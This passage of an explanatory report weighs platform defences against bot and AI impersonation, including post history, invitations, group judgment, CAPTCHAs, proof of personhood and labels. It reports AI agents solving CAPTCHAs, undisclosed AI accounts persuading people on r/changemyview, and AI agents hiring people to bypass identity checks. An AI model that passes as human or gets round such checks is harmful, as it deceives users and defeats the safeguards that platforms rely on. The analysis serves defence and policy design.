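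A visible post history helps readers as well as detectors, because anyone can check whether a self-described nurse claimed to be a pilot last month. Reddit weakened this check by letting users hide their past posts. Moderators soon reported that bot farms were using the option (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026), and one proposed allowing it only for accounts at least a year old. But people also have good reasons to hide their posts, such as avoiding harassment by someone who reads through years of them.

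Reddit still has the hidden information and much more. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) published internal notes from Reddit's spam filter that a fault had shown to a moderator around 2021. One entry described an account about an hour and a half old, with a karma of −1 and four reports against it. It also listed the user's internet provider, email provider, browser and language settings, and technical details of the connection. An operator can change each of these, but making hundreds of accounts look unrelated on all of them takes work. Readers see none of this, so they rely on Reddit to act on it.

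Reddit says it removes 100,000 bot accounts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many it misses. If it catches 90% of new bots, about 11,000 a day escape, and if it catches 99%, about 1,000 do. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, adds that Reddit's updated systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and that users' exposure to spam has fallen by 20% in a year. The fall in exposure is one of the few published effects of any platform's changes, but it probably leaves out accounts that Reddit mistakes for people, which matter most here.

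### People who know one another

Donath describes some Usenet groups as close-knit communities whose members addressed each other by name and asked after each other's families. A machine in such a group would need a life story that stayed consistent for months. This used to be hard for an operator running many accounts, but it no longer is, because a model can store its earlier answers, as Westwood's survey program did. It is still hard to fake a personal connection outside the group. If members have met in person, or an existing member has to vouch for each newcomer, the operator must first deceive or recruit a real person.

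Invitations also let a group punish deception by holding members responsible for any machine they invite. Donath argues that punishment makes conventional signals more reliable, and this should apply to invitations, though the evidence is only indirect. The rock climbers and students in the conversation tests recognised machines better when they shared experience or a campus with the human players. Small groups also give an impersonator few people to reach. Spending months winning the trust of 30 beekeepers is rarely worthwhile except for fraud. The drawback is that strangers can't easily join, and a group that admits only friends of members will tend to admit people like its members.

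Norms about personal detail can make impersonation easier or harder. Where people treat a personal story as evidence, an operator can invent the ideal story, while honest members can only tell what happened to them. Willison (2025) suggests that this freedom to invent, more than anything specific to machines, may explain why the undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview were so persuasive.

Impersonation is harder where members can ask follow-up questions. Donath compares a résumé, which anyone can pad, with a long interview, which requires knowing the subject. Models have a great deal of knowledge, so factual questions no longer work well as an interview. Questions about events within the group, such as what a member said about someone's hive last spring, work better if the group's archive is private, since the operator's software can read a public one.

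### Does group judgment work?

Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that judges whether media are genuine, must give reasons when they call something AI. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) tested their collective verdicts on 285 items, mostly photos with some videos and digital art, that submitters had posted as challenges and whose origin they later revealed. The community judged 72.3% of the items correctly, compared with the 58% it would have got right by calling everything real.

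The errors were lopsided:

| Origin | Items | Judged AI | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 119 | 95 | 24 |
| Real | 166 | 55 | 111 |

The community missed 20% of the AI-made items and wrongly flagged 33% of the real ones as AI-made. Verdicts were right on 85% of the 27 items where at least four people gave reasons and a clear majority formed, but on only 45% of the 20 items with three reasoned verdicts. These groups are small, and items that attract more explanations may be easier to judge, so the difference is weak evidence that discussion itself helps.

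About 70% of the community's comments that gave reasons pointed to a visible detail, such as a hand or a shadow, while only 4% traced the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search. Source evidence still appeared in 21% of the automatic summaries of discussions, because one person who finds the original can settle the question for everyone. Commenters who mentioned their expertise in the subject concluded that an item was real more often than others did, and experts seem to spend much of their effort defending genuine material from suspicious laypeople.

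Group judgment would probably work less well on the text of posts. A newly generated comment has no original to find and no visual flaw, such as a wrong shadow, to point out. Tracing sources would expose copied text, such as the quotations the Rome bots posted, but bots that use language models don't need to copy. A group can do better by judging accounts. In the experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, accounts that users reported were about twice as likely to be bots as the average account.

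Even the error rates from r/RealOrAI would be far too high to justify accusing people. If 4.4% of a forum's comments are machine-written, the share in Spero's data for Reddit, only about 10% of accusations by a group with those error rates would be correct. A forum's members might be less suspicious than people who visit r/RealOrAI to look for fakes, but they would also have less evidence.

Reddit plans to use comments that call an account a bot as one signal in its bot detection. These comments give moderators information that takes little effort to collect, but a hostile group could accuse people with unpopular opinions of being bots to force them to verify that they are human. PPC Land found no specific safeguard against this in Reddit's announcement.

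### Pictures, voices and live video

A profile photo is a conventional signal, meaning one that is easy to fake. Elmas cites an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people rated synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones, so a photo can even give a machine an advantage. In a large online game, about 12,500 players judged images correctly only 62% of the time. Videos were hardly easier to judge than photos in Elmas's data (75% of verdicts were correct, compared with 72%), though the data included only 44 videos.

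Evidence on voices is much thinner. Only two of the audio posts on r/RealOrAI were challenges, too few to analyse. Among commenters who mentioned sound in any kind of post, 74% concluded that the post was AI, often because of an odd voice or speech that didn't match the picture. Elmas takes this as a sign that models still struggle with speech rhythm and synchronisation. The figure measures what listeners believed, but without known answers it can't measure how often they were right.

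A live call should be harder for a machine to fake than a recorded clip. An operator posting text can pick the most human-sounding of many drafts, as Pagan and colleagues did, and can ignore an awkward question. A caller has to answer at once, and silence is suspicious. But labor costs probably no longer limit fake calls, because software can hold many conversations at once, each of which used to need an employee. Live voice is therefore likely to protect a group of friends, who know each other's voices and can ask about last weekend, much better than a room of strangers.

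Requiring voice or video would exclude some deaf people and people who stammer, and it would end anonymity for anyone whose voice or face others might recognise. Video checks can also wrongly reject real people. One Reddit user said that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated, that recordings of herself had not restored it, and that she could not appeal to a human.

### Puzzles and movements

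CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, on the assumption that people solve them easily and programs don't. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of puzzle, from typing distorted letters to sliding a piece into place. The agents looked at a web page and clicked, typed and dragged as a user would. The table shows the average percentage of puzzles that the three strongest agents solved.

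| Agent's model | Ordinary puzzles | Page with distractions | Harder versions | Movements also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 79 | 62 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 66 | 24 | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 70 | 37 | 26 |

The classic distorted-text puzzle no longer works as a defence, since all three solved every one. In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags were consistent with someone working it out, for example a continuous drag instead of a jump. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the same eight kinds of puzzle.

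A 45% pass rate does little to keep agents out if the site allows several attempts. If attempts were independent, three would give an 83% chance of getting in. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so today's agents probably do better. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites work in which an adaptive solver recovered from each new defence within months. Operators without a capable agent can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, at 70 cents per thousand according to the older prices in *Identity Amortization*.

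Puzzles therefore add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account, while everyone has to solve harder ones. By Donath's test, they are now nearly worthless as a signal, though a site may still use them to slow down crude software.

Checks on movement and typing require less effort from honest users, and they have caught ready-made commercial agents in online surveys. An operator can defeat them by recording or imitating human behaviour. Timing is even easier to fake because a program only has to wait. Reddit uses posting speed as one sign of automation, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. This catches careless operators, and perhaps also fast typists and moderators who run scripts for routine work. People who dictate or use assistive software would also move and type unusually, so a platform that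 checks movement and typing needs to give them another way to participate.

### Proof that a person exists

If a user's writing and behavior on a site are inconclusive, the platform can ask for evidence from outside the site. Since March 2026, Reddit has asked accounts that look automated to show that a person is behind them. The company says these requests will be rare, and accounts that fail may face restrictions. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit is starting with methods built into the user's device, such as passkeys and Face ID.

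A passkey is a login stored on a device that requires a physical action, such as touching a sensor. It shows that someone was probably present, but Reddit can't tell whether the same person approved one account or fifty. Honest users and bot operators both need one touch per account, so passkeys mainly stop operations that have no people to do this.

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to limit each person to one credential. World, a scheme Reddit is considering, scans people's irises with its own devices and then lets them prove they are in its database without revealing which entry is theirs. World says it had verified about 18 million people by 2026. Reddit has 121 million daily users, so even if everyone verified by World used Reddit every day, a site-wide requirement would shut out at least 85% of those users until they had their eyes scanned.

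Porcelli proposes building on the digital identity wallets that every EU country must offer its residents. The scheme works in four steps:

1. A person's wallet shows its state-issued identity data to one approved organisation, the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the data and signs a limited number of digital tokens without seeing them, somewhat like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside.
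3. The person's browser hands one token to each website that asks.
4. The website checks the signature and learns that a person vouched for this visitor, but not who.

The issuer never saw the token, so it can't recognise it later, and even an issuer and a website working together couldn't use it to identify the visitor. This improves on current age checks in US states that require them, where one company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify and often collects face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person is visiting.

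Because the tokens are private, a forum can't recognise a visitor from one token to the next, so it can't ban a spammer who returns with another. Porcelli acknowledges that comments and votes need a fixed pseudonym on each site, which the wallets don't yet support. Someone with several wallets could also get around the limit per person by obtaining several sets of tokens. The scheme excludes anyone without an EU wallet or a suitable device, and a government that revokes someone's identity data would also cut off their future tokens.

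Identity renting is a harder problem because cryptography cannot prevent it. Idena, an early system, gave each person one identity after simultaneous live tests. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, mostly through operators who at best paid participants for the use of their keys. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for jobs that include bypassing identity checks, at a median of $25 per task. If a verified identity cost that much, 100 accounts would cost $2,500 instead of $10, so proof of personhood would be valuable even with a rental market. But the people most drawn to renting out their identities would be those who need $25, and some would lose their own access when a platform caught the operator.

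A genuine credential also does not show who composes the text, since a person may hand their tokens to a program. Porcelli accepts this by design. These schemes mainly help by limiting numbers, so they suit votes, polls and public consultations, where the harm comes from one machine pretending to be a thousand people. They are less useful to a support group, whose members need privacy and where a single convincing fake can do harm.

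For ordinary discussion, checking only suspicious accounts seems the better compromise, but even a low error rate would affect many people. If Reddit wrongly suspected one in 1,000 of its daily users, it would ask more than 121,000 people to prove they are human. Many users said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory.

### Labels and bans

Reddit has marked the profiles of permitted automated accounts with an [App] label since 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Developers get the label by registering their software. The label prevents confusion about useful bots, but an operator who wants to pass as a person won't register. It could even help that operator if readers come to assume that every unlabelled account belongs to a human.

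Rules about machine-written text differ from rules about bots. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, declined to restrict AI-written text across the site, calling it "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", but individual communities can set their own rules. A University of Chicago study reports that 27 of 40 social media platforms mention AI-generated content in their policies, and 25 of them apply their existing rules to it. Some also require labels, restrict posting or stop creators from earning money with it. The study analysed the platforms' documents, so it can't show whether the rules changed what people post.

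Enforcing a ban on AI-written posts requires detecting them, which is the problem the ban was meant to solve. The rule against undisclosed AI on r/changemyview, for example, didn't stop the Zurich researchers. But honest people will mostly follow a clear rule, so a ban may make covert machines easier to notice by reducing the amount of model text that real members post.

When accounts are cheap, bans also hurt wrongly banned regulars more than they hurt operators of fake accounts. An operator might lose only a ten-cent account, while a regular banned by mistake loses years of contacts and reputation. Strict enforcement therefore makes most sense where new accounts are expensive and wrongly banned people can appeal.

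### Which features suit which settings?

Each entry in the table rates how well a feature protects against an operator who wants to pass as human. "Measured" means that an experiment, price data or a documented case from the same or a similar kind of setting supports the entry. "Inferred" means that the entry follows from the costs to each side.

| Feature | Short public feed | Discussion forum | Small regular group | Live voice |
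|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code | Weak (measured) | Weak (inferred) | Weak (inferred) | Weak (inferred) |
| Minimum account age | Weak, as old accounts are for sale (measured) | Weak (inferred) | Weak (inferred) | Weak (inferred) |
| Fee | Good against spam (inferred) | Good against spam (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) |
| Invitation by a member | Impractical (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Strong (inferred) | Strong (inferred) |
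| Visible history | Useful to software (measured), little to readers (inferred) | Moderate (inferred) | Good (inferred) | Weak (inferred) |
| Group judgment and reports | Moderate for accounts (measured) | Moderate for pictures (measured), weaker for text (inferred) | Good (inferred) | Unknown |
| Personal questions | Weak, as few people ask (inferred) | Weak on r/changemyview (measured) | Good where members share an experience (measured) | Good (inferred) |
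| CAPTCHA | Weak (measured) | Weak (measured) | Weak (measured) | Weak (measured) |
| Typing and movement checks | Moderate for now (inferred from surveys) | Moderate for now (inferred from surveys) | Moderate for now (inferred) | Not applicable |
| Proof of personhood | Good against mass accounts (inferred), but rentable (measured) | Good against mass accounts (inferred), but rentable (measured) | Weak against a single fake (inferred) | Weak against a single fake (inferred) |
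| Labels and bans | Weak (inferred) | Weak on r/changemyview (measured) | Moderate, as exclusion hurts (inferred) | Weak (inferred) |
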